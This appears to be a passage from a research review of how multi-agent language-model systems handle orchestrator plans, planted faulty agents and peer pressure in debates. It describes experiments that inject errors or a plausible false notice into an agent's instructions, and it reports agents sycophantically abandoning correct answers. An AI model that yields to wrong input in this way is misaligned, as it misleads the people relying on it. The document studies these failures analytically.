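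tool accuracy = (expected tools that the agents used) / (all expected tools)

Removing an expected tool lowers this score by construction. Removing a superfluous tool leaves it unchanged, and so does adding one. A specialist can therefore lose points by removing a tool but can never gain any, even if the orchestrator's plan was needlessly long. (A table in the paper describes the score as a Jaccard similarity, which would reward the removal of superfluous tools, but the equation doesn't.)

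The benchmark can record a departure as harmful even when the user may not notice any difference. For example, suppose a specialist should add a cooling system, update its settings and then query the result. If it skips the query because the update has already returned the new settings, the simulated building is the same. But the tool score falls to two thirds, and the score for the order of steps can fall to zero, because a step counts only if the agent used every tool expected in it.

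This probably also explains why departures seemed to do more harm on simple tasks. A specialist that removes one expected tool loses a sixth of them if the task expects six, but all of them if it expects only one. After a departure, accuracy was 30.1% lower on tasks that needed one agent and one tool, and 10.1% lower on tasks that needed several of each.

Removing only superfluous tools would not have caused a drop, so the large drop after removals means that specialists either often removed tools that the researchers considered necessary or removed tools mostly in runs that were already going badly.

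The second possibility matters because nobody randomly assigned specialists to depart from the plan. Suppose the orchestrator tells the heating specialist to use a battery tool that isn't among the tools the specialist's prompt allows. The specialist sensibly drops the instruction, and the run scores badly because no agent has dealt with the battery. The data would show a tool removal followed by low accuracy, although the orchestrator made the mistake.

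Weak orchestrators could produce the same pattern across many runs. Specialists departed from the plan more often when they were larger than the orchestrator, but in those cases the orchestrator tended to be one of the smaller models and to write worse plans. Comparing cases with the same size difference removes only part of this problem, because all but the most extreme differences still include both strong and weak orchestrators.

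Another possible bias works in the opposite direction. The 30-billion-parameter model sometimes timed out or crashed. If it was the orchestrator and produced no plan, the specialists had nothing to depart from. Counting such runs as adherence would lower the average for followed plans and make departures look less harmful than they were. The study doesn't explain how it classified these runs.

Most of the models were also small, and the largest tier, GPT-4o-mini, dates from 2024. Accuracy exceeded 90% with GPT-4o-mini as the orchestrator, but *OptAgent* doesn't report departures separately for those runs. The 9% estimate therefore mainly describes small models that run on local computers, and the share could be quite different for current models.

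### Bad plans cost far more

When specialists follow every instruction, the orchestrator's plan limits how well they can do. In *OptAgent*, a better orchestrator raised accuracy substantially even when the specialists stayed small, while better specialists did little to compensate for a weak orchestrator. If the orchestrator assigns a task to the wrong agent or puts the steps in the wrong order, a specialist that follows the plan won't correct the mistake, however capable it is.

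The way the orchestrator plans also made a large difference. The study compared three modes:

- In one-stage planning, the orchestrator reads full descriptions of every agent and tool and writes the detailed plan in one pass. Average accuracy was 26%.
- In two-stage planning, it first selects agents and tools by name and then reads full descriptions of only the selected tools. Average accuracy was 70%.
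- In the decentralized mode, it gives each specialist a goal, and the specialist chooses its own tools and parameters. Average accuracy was 66%.

This comparison is better evidence about independence than the comparison of followed and changed plans, because the researchers set the mode and ran the same requests in each. When specialists chose their own tools, performance was about 4 points lower than with the better kind of central plan and about 39 points higher than with the worse kind. Whether independence helps therefore depends on the plan it replaces. Similarly, Hirzel and Jabbarvand found that single programming agents did worse with a subpar plan than with none.

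The decentralized mode took about 36% longer in total than two-stage planning, because each specialist had to work out for itself how to do its task.

Most of the shortfall in the centralized modes comes from one-stage planning by the smaller orchestrators. One-stage planning averaged 26% over all five orchestrators but more than 90% with GPT-4o-mini, so the other four must have averaged about 10%. Their one-stage runs make up 1,060 of the 2,650 centralized cases and account for roughly 36 of the 52 points lost. These models apparently couldn't turn a prompt with 72 tool descriptions into a usable plan.

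The specialists in those runs had few grounds to question the plan, so their obedience was mostly not excess deference. A specialist could notice a missing parameter or a tool that it wasn't allowed to use, but it didn't have the user's request, so it could rarely tell that the orchestrator had misunderstood the task or left out a step. The 39.3 points lost while specialists followed the plan are therefore an upper limit on the loss from excess deference, and the true loss is probably far lower.

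More recent models still differ widely as orchestrators. *SwarmBench* tested ten models in this role, each with the same pool of subagent models. The orchestrator had to rely on its subagents because it could not use tools, answer the task itself, or see all of the task context. Average scores over eight kinds of task ranged from 25.15 for Qwen3-30B to 50.49 for GPT-5.4.

Those differences reflect how well each model split up the work, chose and instructed subagents, and combined their results. A language model scored these abilities separately and gave the lowest scores for combining results. Poor combining happens after the subagents have finished, so changing how readily they follow instructions wouldn't prevent it. *SwarmBench* doesn't report how often subagents departed from their assignments.

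### Errors planted in the agent that gives instructions

Researchers can study deference to a bad instruction more directly by planting an error and observing how the other agents respond. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) made one agent at a time faulty, without telling the others, in six systems running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The tasks were programming, mathematics, translation and judging texts.

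In the main experiments, the faulty agent was one that did the work, such as a programmer. Performance fell by 5.5 points in hierarchical systems, 10.5 in flat systems where agents talk to each other as equals, and 23.7 in linear systems where each agent passes its work to the next. Part of the difference may come from the tasks, since one of the linear systems and one of the flat systems were tested only on programming, where planted errors lowered performance most.

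Huang and colleagues attribute the advantage of hierarchy to a higher-level agent that sees several answers to the same problem and can reject a bad one. Their result shows that a sound coordinator can limit the damage from a faulty worker. The coordinator was never the faulty agent in these experiments, so they did not test whether workers can limit the damage from a faulty coordinator.

A smaller comparison on programming tasks did test systems in which the agent assigning the tasks was faulty. In Camel, a "user" agent instructs an "assistant" agent, and in MetaGPT, an engineer agent implements a product manager agent's specifications.

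| System | Score with a faulty task-giver | Score with a faulty worker |
|---|---|---|
| Camel | 25.3 | 29.3 |
| MetaGPT | 22.0 | 26.8 |

The faulty task-giver did more damage in both systems. Huang and colleagues explain that Camel's assistant struggles to recognise bad instructions because its role is merely to follow them. But the differences are small, about seven of the benchmark's 164 problems in Camel and eight in MetaGPT, and chance could account for either.

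Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, found a much larger difference between coordinators and workers. They edited one agent's standing instructions to include a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. Then they measured how many agents adopted the notice, meaning they repeated its claim or relied on it. Agents that mentioned it only to reject it didn't count. Two of the systems, built with the frameworks CrewAI and LangGraph, had a coordinator that assigned work to several workers.

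| Framework | Adoption when the coordinator had the notice | Adoption when a worker had it |
|---|---|---|
| CrewAI | 100% | 15.9% |
| LangGraph | 100% | 9.7% |

When the coordinator had the notice, all the workers ended up adopting it, including a reviewer. This reviewer may have had little chance to catch the error, because in CrewAI it saw the other workers' results only through the manager. The researchers also planted the notice in the first agent of four other systems that had no central coordinator. In three of these, every agent adopted it, including an AutoGen reviewer that could read the entire group chat. In the fourth, a LangChain pipeline, 89.2% of agents adopted it.

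These figures measure how readily agents pass on a coordinator's claim, but not how often they should have doubted it. The notice was plausible, so an agent that accepted it was too deferential only if it could have looked up the data source or had seen evidence that the source hadn't moved.

The low figures for workers are also hard to interpret. They could mean that coordinators filter out their workers' mistakes, and Xie and colleagues describe LangGraph's supervisor as cutting off the spread. But in some runs the coordinator may have had nothing to filter, because the worker with the notice never mentioned it or the supervisor never called on that worker. Each system had four agents, so if the worker had always repeated the notice, adoption would have been at least 25%, unless the measure left that worker out.

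### A model of how errors spread

Xie and colleagues also describe the spread with an equation borrowed from models of contagion. Let s_i(t) be the probability that agent i has adopted the claim in round t. In the next round it is:

s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ) · s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) · [1 − ∏(1 − β · s_j(t))]

The product runs over all agents j whose messages agent i can read. β is the probability that agent i picks up the claim from one agent that holds it. δ is the rate at which agents drop the claim, whether by correcting or forgetting it.

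To estimate these values, the researchers ran five agents for five rounds in several arrangements. When every agent could read every other agent's messages, β was 0.37. At that value, an agent that reads the claim in one message would adopt it 37% of the time, and one that reads it in four messages would adopt it 84% of the time (1 − 0.63⁴). The equation counts each message as a separate chance of persuasion, even if all four repeat the same original mistake.

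The estimates of δ ran from zero to 0.025. These runs used a random codeword in place of a false claim, and a codeword isn't true or false, so the agents had no error to correct. The low estimates show that agents keep repeating a string once they have it, but they don't show how often agents would correct a false claim.

According to the model, a claim initially spreads if β · ρ > δ, where ρ is the spectral radius of the communication network, a number that is larger when messages have more ways to circulate among the agents. In a one-way chain, no message returns to an earlier agent, so ρ is zero and the condition predicts no spread. Yet the codeword reached 92% of the agents in such a chain. The condition is therefore a poor guide for systems in which each agent passes its work to the next.

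*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) found that multi-agent systems can tolerate faulty members better than this suggests. It used Byzantine fault tolerance, a standard from distributed computing for systems in which some members send false or contradictory messages. Systems of language-model agents were more reliable than systems of traditional agents across various network arrangements, so language-model agents evidently do more than relay what they receive. But this comparison doesn't show how they respond when the agent giving them orders is faulty.

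### How often agents caught the errors

Huang's experiments show that agents can catch many errors if their instructions permit it, though neither those experiments nor Xie's directly measured how often a subagent recognised an orchestrator's error. Huang's team tested a remedy called Challenger, which added the ability to challenge other agents' results to each agent's role description. They tested it on Self-collaboration, a linear system with an analyst, a programmer and a tester. They made the programmer faulty in two ways, by rewriting its role description so that it produced errors and by inserting errors into its messages.

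| | No errors planted | Faulty role description | Errors in messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original roles | 76.2 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| Agents may challenge others | 74.6 | 70.7 | 72.0 |
| An extra agent checks messages | 76.4 | 74.4 | 67.7 |
| Both | 76.8 | 75.0 | 73.8 |

Permission to challenge recovered 83% of the loss in one case and 88% in the other. It lowered performance by 1.6 points when there were no planted errors, perhaps because agents sometimes challenged correct work. The agents ran on the same model before and after the change, so much of the original loss must have come from errors they could detect but did not correct. This is good evidence that the agents deferred too much, and that designers can cause this by defining an agent's role too narrowly.

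In this test, though, the faulty agent was a programmer with no more authority than the tester who received its work. An agent may be less willing to challenge an orchestrator than a peer. A plan is also harder to check than a program, which an agent can run. Huang and colleagues didn't report results for the same remedy when the agent assigning tasks was faulty.

Agents also caught some kinds of error more easily than others. Syntax errors did less damage than well-formed code that did the wrong thing. In some systems, performance even improved when the researchers increased the share of faulty lines in a message from 40% to 60%, because the errors became easier to notice and other agents asked for corrections. In one run, an agent asked to repair a planted error also fixed an older mistake nearby. But agents in all six systems could overlook a bug if a comment in the code claimed that it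 had already been corrected. A wrong plan is probably also hard to catch, since it can be well written and confidently worded.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined 95 failed runs with errors that nobody had planted. In most of them, the trace contained enough evidence to prevent the failure. In about a third of the runs, agents detected the error but their response didn't remove it. These results overstate how badly agents handle errors in general, because runs in which an agent fixes the error are likely to succeed and so be left out of the sample. Still, more scepticism among subagents wouldn't have been enough in the runs where an agent had already detected the error.

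To find where an error could have been stopped, researchers need to know what each agent would have done without it. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran the same questions with and without a planted error in six arrangements of agents, including a hierarchy, a debate and a sequence. They used a language model to compare each agent's inputs and outputs across the two runs, then estimated from these comparisons how strongly each agent passes on an error it receives.

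In the simplest case, with one kind of error and agents working in sequence, the agents' effects on the error multiply. If the first agent halves the size of an error and the second passes on 1.2 times what it receives, the final error is 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 times the original. The full method extends this to several kinds of error at once and to agents that receive messages from several sources. Its predictions of how strongly a planted error would affect the final output had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured effects, compared with 0.47 for a model that predicted the final effect directly.

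Yu and colleagues then gave retrieved documents to the agent that their method identified as the weak point. Accuracy rose by an average of 19 percentage points over runs without retrieval, while the number of tokens (the units of text that a model processes) rose by 16%. Because the comparison was with runs without retrieval, giving the documents to any agent would probably have produced some of that gain. But the result is consistent with what Pitre and colleagues found in the debates they studied, where access to evidence reduced failures far more than changes to the agents' roles or hierarchy. An agent with the relevant documents can check an instruction against them, so it can reject a wrong instruction without becoming more likely to reject a right one.

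## Experiments on yielding to peers and holding out

A trace seldom shows what an agent would have done without the other agents. Researchers can find out by having the agent answer alone first, as in a debate, and then again after it has seen its peers' answers, with or without their reasons. A flip is a change from the first answer to the second. If the questions have known answers, researchers can count the flips from right to wrong and from wrong to right.

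An agent can change its answer after hearing from its peers without deferring to them. Suppose an agent calculates that a train takes two hours to cover 300 kilometres at 120 kilometres an hour, and a peer points out that 300 divided by 120 is 2.5. If the agent checks the division and changes its answer, it has responded to a good reason. Even when peers give no reasons, the fact that four of them disagree with an agent is some evidence that it made a mistake. The agent might also have changed its answer if someone had only asked it to think again.

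A surplus of right-to-wrong flips doesn't show that agents prefer wrong answers, either. Let c be the share of agents that start with the right answer, v the rate at which those agents give it up, and r the rate at which the other agents switch to it. Accuracy then changes by:

r · (1 − c) − v · c

In a hypothetical group of 100 agents, 80 start with the right answer. If 10% of those 80 switch to a wrong answer (v) and 30% of the other 20 switch to the right one (r), eight agents lose the right answer and six gain it. Accuracy falls from 80% to 78%, even though an agent that starts out wrong is three times as likely to correct its answer as an agent that starts out right is to abandon it.

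### Many answers change without any peers

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* measured how many answers would have changed even if the agents had not seen their peers' answers. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions and disagreed on about a fifth of them. Each copy then answered 1,040 of the disputed questions again under three conditions: reconsidering alone, seeing the peers' answers, and seeing those answers with the peers' reasoning. This gave 5,200 cases, one for each copy and question.

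Agents that reconsidered alone changed their answer in 37% of cases, so the study attributes a change to the peers only if the agent had kept its answer when it reconsidered alone. In 960 (29.3%) of the 3,277 cases where it had, the agent adopted a peer's answer after seeing the peers' answers without their reasoning. In another 487 cases, the agent adopted a peer's answer only after reading the reasoning.

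| When the agent changed its answer | Cases | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When reconsidering alone | 1,923 | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Only after seeing peers' answers | 960 | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Only after reading peers' reasoning | 487 | 166 | 146 | 175 |

There were 2,436 flips in total after agents saw the bare answers, so a study without the control would have counted about two and a half times as much conformity. Even the 29.3% is probably somewhat too high, because GPT-4o's answers to the same prompt can vary. On a different set of questions, two answers to an identical prompt differed 22.4% of the time. An agent can therefore keep its answer in the control by chance and change it after seeing the bare answers, and the change would count as conformity.

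The wording of the request also affects how often answers change. On that other set of questions, a neutral request to answer again changed 8.8% of answers, while an explicit request to reconsider changed 16.7%. Debate prompts usually contain a request of this kind, so part of what looks like peer influence comes from the prompt.

In the 487 cases where only reasoning moved the agent, it did slightly more harm than good. But these agents had already kept their answers both when they reconsidered alone and when they saw only their peers' answers, so they don't represent how agents usually respond to reasons. Across all 5,200 cases, reasoning helped slightly. Individual accuracy was 42.2% after agents reconsidered alone, 44.5% after they saw peers' answers and 45.9% after they also read the reasoning.

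Reading one another's reasoning did not make the agents' majority vote more accurate than reconsidering alone. Over all 4,900 questions, the vote was right 77.35% of the time either way, and reading used 57% more tokens. Compared with reconsidering alone, reading turned 107 wrong majority answers right and 107 right ones wrong.

### Agents that give up right answers

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, give some of the most direct evidence that agents yield to their peers. They formed ten groups of three agents from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and compared the majority vote on the agents' first answers with the majority vote after two rounds of debate. Debate lowered accuracy in all ten groups on common-sense questions, in seven groups on exam questions from many subjects, and in four on school mathematics.

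Many of these differences are small. The largest loss was in a group with one Llama and two Mistral agents, whose score on the exam questions fell from 40.0% to 28.0%. A group with one agent of each kind improved on the same questions, from 57.8% to 63.4%.

Agents gave up right answers most often when no peer shared them, and less often as more peers agreed. Wynn and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence of social influence, but an agent tends to be alone with a right answer on questions its peers find hard, and it may have been unsure too. The experiment had no condition in which agents reconsidered without seeing their peers' answers, so it can't show how many of these agents would have changed their answers anyway. The debate prompt also instructed agents to use their peers' reasoning as "additional advice", which invites them to give it some weight.

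Wynn and colleagues then told the agents that they would score one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one, and that they should maximise their score. This did not significantly reduce right-to-wrong flips and in many cases increased them. If agents had been changing their answers out of politeness, a reward for correctness should have reduced the flips. The result makes more sense if they treated their peers' agreement as evidence of the right answer. Alternatively, these models may not respond much to promised points.

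*The Cost of Consensus* used larger teams, each made up of ten copies of one small model. Its prompt warned agents that their peers might be wrong. After three rounds of debate, the study compared each team with a team whose agents had revised their own answers without seeing each other's.

| Test and model | Right answers given up | Wrong answers corrected | Agents matching the most common earlier answer | Team accuracy after debate | Team accuracy after revising alone |
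|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, Qwen2.5-7B | 6.9% | 18.8% | 73.4% | 58.8% | 61.0% |
| Arithmetic, Ministral-3-8B | 70.0% | 10.7% | 26.5% | 20.7% | 48.3% |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1-8B | 10.9% | 8.0% | 58.4% | 39.3% | 41.0% |
| Exam questions, Qwen2.5-7B | 12.9% | 18.9% | 85.5% | 60.7% | 66.7% |
| Exam questions, Ministral-3-8B | 14.8% | 17.7% | 80.5% | 62.0% | 65.3% |
| Exam questions, Llama-3.1-8B | 21.4% | 15.8% | 70.2% | 45.0% | 47.7% |

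Ministral's agents gave up right answers without converging on a common one, so the 70.0% in the table doesn't measure deference. Only 26.5% of them gave the answer that had been most common in the previous round, and agreement within the team was lower after debate (42.3%) than after revising alone (55.2%). *The Cost of Consensus* calls this contextual fragility, meaning that the longer prompt disrupts the model's reasoning whatever the peers say.

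A limit on reply length probably explains much of it. With a 350-token limit on the exam questions, Ministral wrote so much about its peers' reasoning that 82.2% of its replies had no usable answer. When the researchers raised that limit to 1,024 tokens, the share of agents matching the majority rose from 19.5% to 80.5%. They kept the 350-token limit on the arithmetic test, so agents may have run out of space in many of the cases where a right answer was counted as "given up".

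Agents also deferred to the majority less than the high match rates suggest. With Qwen agents answering the exam questions, 85.5% matched the most common earlier answer, but only 12.9% of those with a right answer gave it up. Many of the matching agents had probably already held the majority's answer.

Revising alone beat debate in all six comparisons and used at most half as many tokens, in some cases less than a third. The differences are not statistically significant for Llama. For Qwen on arithmetic, the significance test compared debate with another control, in which agents read their peers' reasoning about unrelated problems. That control reached 63.2%, higher than debate on the actual problem. For these small models, relevant advice from copies of themselves helped no more than irrelevant text. This could be because copies of a model give one another little new information, rather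 than because they are too deferential.

### How a wrong message persuades

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* tested what makes agents adopt a wrong answer by showing them a single peer message recommending one. The message gave either the answer alone or the answer with one of three additions: an assertion that it was correct, general text that did nothing to solve the problem, or a plausible but false explanation.

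| Peer message | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| Assertion that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| General text that solves nothing | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| Plausible false explanation | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

The researchers selected the 500 cases from questions on which GPT-4o had already shown signs of giving up right answers to its peers. The rates therefore don't measure how often agents yield in ordinary debates, and they make GPT-4o look worse than the other two models. The test also assigned each agent a correct earlier answer, but the agent had actually given that answer in only 253 of the 500 cases. An agent may abandon an answer more easily if it never reached that answer itself.

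The differences within each column are more informative. All three models accepted a wrong answer more often when it came with a plausible false explanation than when it came with general, empty text. GPT-4o also accepted a wrong answer more often with the empty text than as a bare assertion, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash accepted it less often. GPT-4o may have responded partly to length, since the messages were not equally long. DeepSeek's pattern suggests that its response depended on whether the text supported the answer.

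An agent persuaded by a false explanation makes a mistake in reasoning as well as in deferring. It has reason to question the explanation only if it can find the flaw.

### Agents that hold on to wrong answers

The same GPT-4o data also contain evidence of the opposite error. When agents reconsidered alone and kept their answer, that answer was right in 1,466 cases and wrong in 1,811. In 920 of the wrong cases, at least one peer had the right answer.

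| Agent's first answer | Cases | What happened after the agent saw peers' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1,466 | 295 (20%) adopted a wrong answer from a peer |
| Wrong, with at least one correct peer | 920 | 349 (38%) adopted the right answer |

The other 571 agents that saw a peer's correct answer didn't adopt it. That is almost twice as many as the 295 agents that gave up a right answer. If every missed correction counted as excess independence, then excess independence would be the larger problem in this experiment.

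But many of the 571 had little reason to choose differently. Only 205 of all the agents with wrong answers saw a majority of peers with the right answer. The rest saw a correct peer that was outnumbered or tied, and a bare letter gave them no way to tell which peer to believe. Some of the 571 also switched to a different wrong answer, so they weren't holding out.

Seeing their peers' reasoning made agents more willing to change their answers, but not much better at telling which changes to make. After an adjustment for how many peers shared each agent's first answer, agents adopted an available right answer in 33% of cases when they saw only their peers' answers and in 40% when they also saw the reasoning. Harmful adoption rose by a similar amount, from 24% to 32%.

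*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* tested agents on logic puzzles and found that they lean towards their first answer. Each puzzle has several characters: knights, who always tell the truth; knaves, who always lie; and a spy, who can do either. The agents have to work out who is which from the characters' statements. They discuss one character at a time, and after each discussion every agent decides whether to change its label for that character.

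Agents in a minority were better at keeping a right label than at correcting a wrong one. The study calls this the minority correction asymmetry and attributes it to a bias towards the initial stance. Such a bias would produce the asymmetry, since an agent that ignored its peers completely would keep every right label and correct no wrong ones. But correcting a wrong label is also the harder task. An agent can keep a right label by doing nothing, while to correct a wrong one it must choose between two other labels, and the majority may be recommending the wrong one of the two.

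The study also measured how often agents in a majority with the wrong label switched to the right one. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 34.4% of cases and GPT-5-mini in 30.0%, but the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in only 3.6%. As in Pitre's debates, an agent that kept the majority's wrong answer may not have been deferring to the others. When the majority had the right label, agents in it kept that label more than 97% of the time, whichever model they used.

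Accuracy on these puzzles rose after debate, from 17.3% to 69.3% with four characters and from 3.3% to 36.0% with eight. Some of the gain probably came from extra reasoning, since the procedure made agents work through each puzzle one character at a time, and there was no control group that reconsidered alone for comparison. A supervising agent also broke ties. Debate may have worked better here than on quizzes that mostly test knowledge because agents could check a peer's argument against the characters' statements. When agents followed arguments that a separate language model had rated as sound, they were right in more than 90% of cases.

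### Uncertain models yield more

A good reasoner should give more weight to advice when it is less sure of its own answer. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, tested whether language models do this. They asked each of seven models the same question many times (100 times for the open models and 50 for GPT-5.4) and measured how much its answers varied, using entropy:

H = −∑ p(a) · log₂ p(a)

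Here p(a) is the share of samples in which the model chose answer a. H is 0 if the model always gives the same answer and 1 bit if it gives each of two answers half the time. The researchers then let the model choose among four options, suggested a fifth that was always wrong, and asked the model to keep its choice or switch.

| Questions | All seven models, H = 0 | All seven models, H > 0 | GPT-5.4, H = 0 | GPT-5.4, H > 0 |
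|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 29.0% | 39.6% | 16.6% | 18.1% |
| Medical treatment | 24.5% | 35.1% | 9.8% | 16.3% |
| Economics | 10.1% | 37.6% | 5.5% | 21.9% |
| Business | 16.2% | 29.9% | 13.9% | 29.9% |

The table gives the share of cases in which models switched answers. They yielded more when they were uncertain, but they also gave up answers that they had given every time, which Guo and colleagues call pure sycophancy. The behaviour isn't confined to the GPT-4o generation, because GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, also yielded, though less than the average in most of these comparisons. Some of GPT-5.4's figures rest on few questions. For example, it was uncertain about only around 30 of the 300 economics questions.

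The suggestion in these tests came from a user and was always wrong, so the experiment couldn't reward a model for taking good advice. Switching did no harm if the model's first answer was already wrong. A model can give the same wrong answer a hundred times, so it can be sensible to give up even a consistent answer.

### More peers help only if they disagree with one another

In a further test with GPT-4o, *Not All Flips Are Conformity* controlled how many of an agent's four peers had the right answer.

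| Peers with the right answer | Agent's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None of four | 5.6% |
| One of four | 14.0% |
| Two of four | 61.2% |
| Three of four | 89.2% |

The agent's answer depended largely on what most of its peers answered. A lone correct peer against three wrong ones added just over eight percentage points, while a second correct peer added 47. The number of peers who agree is a poor guide if they are copies of one model, because copies tend to make the same mistakes.

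A few peers are enough to produce most of this effect. In *The Cost of Consensus*, 69.4% of Qwen agents gave the most common earlier answer on the arithmetic test when they saw two peers, compared with 73.4% when they saw nine. On the exam questions, the share rose from 77.2% with two peers to 85.5% with nine. Agents that saw peers were never more accurate than agents revising alone, regardless of the number of peers.

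Unanimity among peers seems to matter more than their number. In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) took questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly and confidently by itself, then showed it arguments for a wrong answer from several other models. When one of those models gave the correct answer instead, the rate at which Llama gave up its answer fell by 54 to 73 percentage points.

This effect is far larger than the eight-point gain from a lone correct peer with GPT-4o. The most likely explanation is that Kumarappan and Mujoo's dissenter supported an answer that Llama already preferred, so Llama only had to keep it. An agent that is wrong has to abandon its own answer and adopt the outnumbered peer's, which is much harder. If so, adding a dissenter does more to keep correct agents from switching than to correct wrong ones.

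Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, also found that a third agent can help. They looked at debates that began with the agents disagreeing and at least one of them right. Without a judge, pairs of agents failed to agree unanimously on the right answer in 55–86% of these debates, depending on the models and questions. Groups of three failed in 27–52%. These failures include debates that ended in disagreement, so they aren't all cases of an agent giving in.

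### Who is said to be speaking

Guo and colleagues found that models generally switched to a wrong suggestion more often as the claimed expertise of its source increased. They presented the same suggestion as a neutral option, as the user's own opinion, and as the view of a relevant expert, such as the attending physician or a panel of senior economists. Some models switched more often even when they had been certain of their original answer, while the expert's view affected GPT-5.4 mainly when it was uncertain.

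In a multi-agent system, a developer can call an agent a "senior economist" in its prompt without giving it an economist's knowledge. Giving more weight to experts is reasonable because they are more often right, but a peer that yields to this title is relying on evidence the developer made up.

In Kumarappan and Mujoo's experiments, Llama accepted a wrong answer in about 36% of cases when unnamed sources each argued for it. Adding a closing sentence that said all the sources agreed raised this to 81%, and giving the models' names didn't raise it further. The sentence added no information, because the arguments already showed that every source gave the same answer. Other researchers have tried to reduce bias in debates by hiding who said what. That could help where agents favour particular speakers, but it wouldn't have helped here.

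Llama also accepted the same arguments more often when they appeared as its own earlier messages or as tool output than when they came in a user's message. Tool output had as strong an effect as the earlier messages, so a preference for its own past statements cannot fully explain the result. Llama may treat a user's claims more critically than other text in its prompt. The experiment made Llama choose a letter without reasoning first, so a model that can reason before answering may yield less.

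Guo and colleagues attribute yielding under certainty to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models towards answers that people rate highly. Raters may prefer agreement, so this training could reward a model for giving in. Kumarappan and Mujoo tested this explanation by comparing four families of models before and after such training. In 10 of 12 comparisons, the models yielded at least as often before the training as after it. These small models therefore already tend to go along with repeated claims once they have learned to predict text, and later training may even reduce this tendency.

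### Agreeable and contrary agents

If agents yield too readily, a prompt could tell them to be more contrary. Yao and colleagues wrote eight prompts, ranging from a "troublemaker" that reasons independently and is willing to disagree to a "peacemaker" that puts harmony first. They tested all the combinations in two-agent debates, using Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

| Pair, on common-sense questions | Without a personality prompt | Worst combination | Best combination |
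|---|---|---|---|
| Two Qwen agents | 83.62% | 81.98% | 83.87% |
| One Qwen and one Llama agent | 81.00% | 78.95% | 82.06% |

Two Qwen agents did worst when both were peacemakers. Yao and colleagues recommend mixing peacemakers with troublemakers, because the best combinations usually contained both. But the pair of agents running different models did best when both were troublemakers.

The gains are also too small to support a strong recommendation. The percentages fit a test of 1,221 questions, so the best of 81 combinations for the mixed pair answered about 13 more questions correctly than the pair without personality prompts. For the Qwen pair, the best of 45 combinations gained three questions. Trying that many combinations will turn up a slightly better one by chance. The losses from very agreeable pairs are more believable because Yao and colleagues saw them repeatedly. On harder questions,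 the gap between the best and worst combinations reached 5.9 percentage points.

They also report a correlation of 0.90 between how sycophantic an agent appeared and how often it abandoned a correct position. A language model judged the sycophancy, partly by whether the agent had changed its response to match others without reasoning independently. Both measures therefore count some of the same behaviour, so the correlation would be high even if sycophancy caused few of the errors.

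*Not All Flips Are Conformity* shows that a general instruction to be more independent does little because it reduces helpful adoptions of peers' answers as well as harmful ones. The researchers predicted which GPT-4o agents were most likely to adopt a peer's answer and told the top fifth to be more independent. Within that group, harmful adoptions fell by 1.4 percentage points and helpful ones by 2.1. Accuracy didn't change detectably.

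The researchers used the answer key to find agents that had started with a right answer, and gave the same kind of instruction to the 20% of them most at risk of losing it. Accuracy rose by 14.6 points. Developers can't select agents this way because they don't have the answer key. In the notation of the first section, making agents more independent lowers f, the rate at which they follow wrong input, but raises d, the rate at which they ignore right input.

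### From quiz peers to orchestrators

In all of these experiments, agents were free to reject the advice they received. Subagents probably yield more to an orchestrator, because its instructions also have authority. Xie and colleagues observed complete adoption of a coordinator's false notice, which would fit this explanation. The experiments with claimed expertise also suggest that authority increases yielding, but they are an imperfect comparison because an expert's opinion, unlike the right to assign work, is evidence about the answer.

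A subagent also tends to hear from only one orchestrator, so it has no majority to follow and no dissenter to back it up when it doubts the plan. It would lack the protection that one dissenter gave Llama unless the developer let subagents see one another's messages or the user's request.

Quizzes probably make holding out look less harmful than it is in delegated work. In a quiz, every agent sees the same question, and a copy's answer adds little that the agent couldn't have worked out itself. In the web-shop example from the first section, the reviewer has run the tests and found that the cart page shows a blank line. The editing agent can't discover this by thinking harder about its own code, so it loses that information if it ignores the reviewer. The finding that revising alone matches or beats debate therefore shouldn't be extended to teams whose members see different information.

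These experiments also limited agents to keeping or changing their quiz answers, whereas a subagent doing delegated work can follow part of an instruction, ask a question or run a test. The debates lasted only a few rounds, so they couldn't show whether agents gradually lose track of an instruction over a long task.

A flip experiment for orchestrators would have to start differently, with the subagent writing its own plan from the user's request. The subagent would then receive the orchestrator's plan, which would be right in some runs and wrong in others. A control group of subagents would revise their own plans without seeing another. The share of the orchestrator's right plans that subagents rejected would give d, and the share of its wrong plans that they accepted would give f. Comparing both with the control group would show how much of each the orchestrator had caused.

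## Tests of cause: tracing blame and changing who decides

Flip experiments give an agent the same question under different conditions to show what influenced it. Researchers can test a whole failed run in a similar way, by changing one thing and checking whether the run then succeeds. Some imagine the change and its effect while reading the log. Others edit a message and replay the run from that point, or redesign the system so that a different agent makes the final decision.

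MAST labels can't replace such tests, because an error caused the failure only if the run would have succeeded without it.

### Naming the agent and the step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, turn this condition into a definition. Take a failed run in which agent i made a mistake at step t. Replace the mistake with a correct action, keep the earlier steps and let the later ones adjust. If the run then succeeds, the mistake was decisive. With Z = 1 for failure and Z = 0 for success:

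decisive(i, t) = 1 if Z(original run) = 1 and Z(corrected run) = 0; otherwise 0

If a run contains several decisive errors, the earliest one gets the blame.

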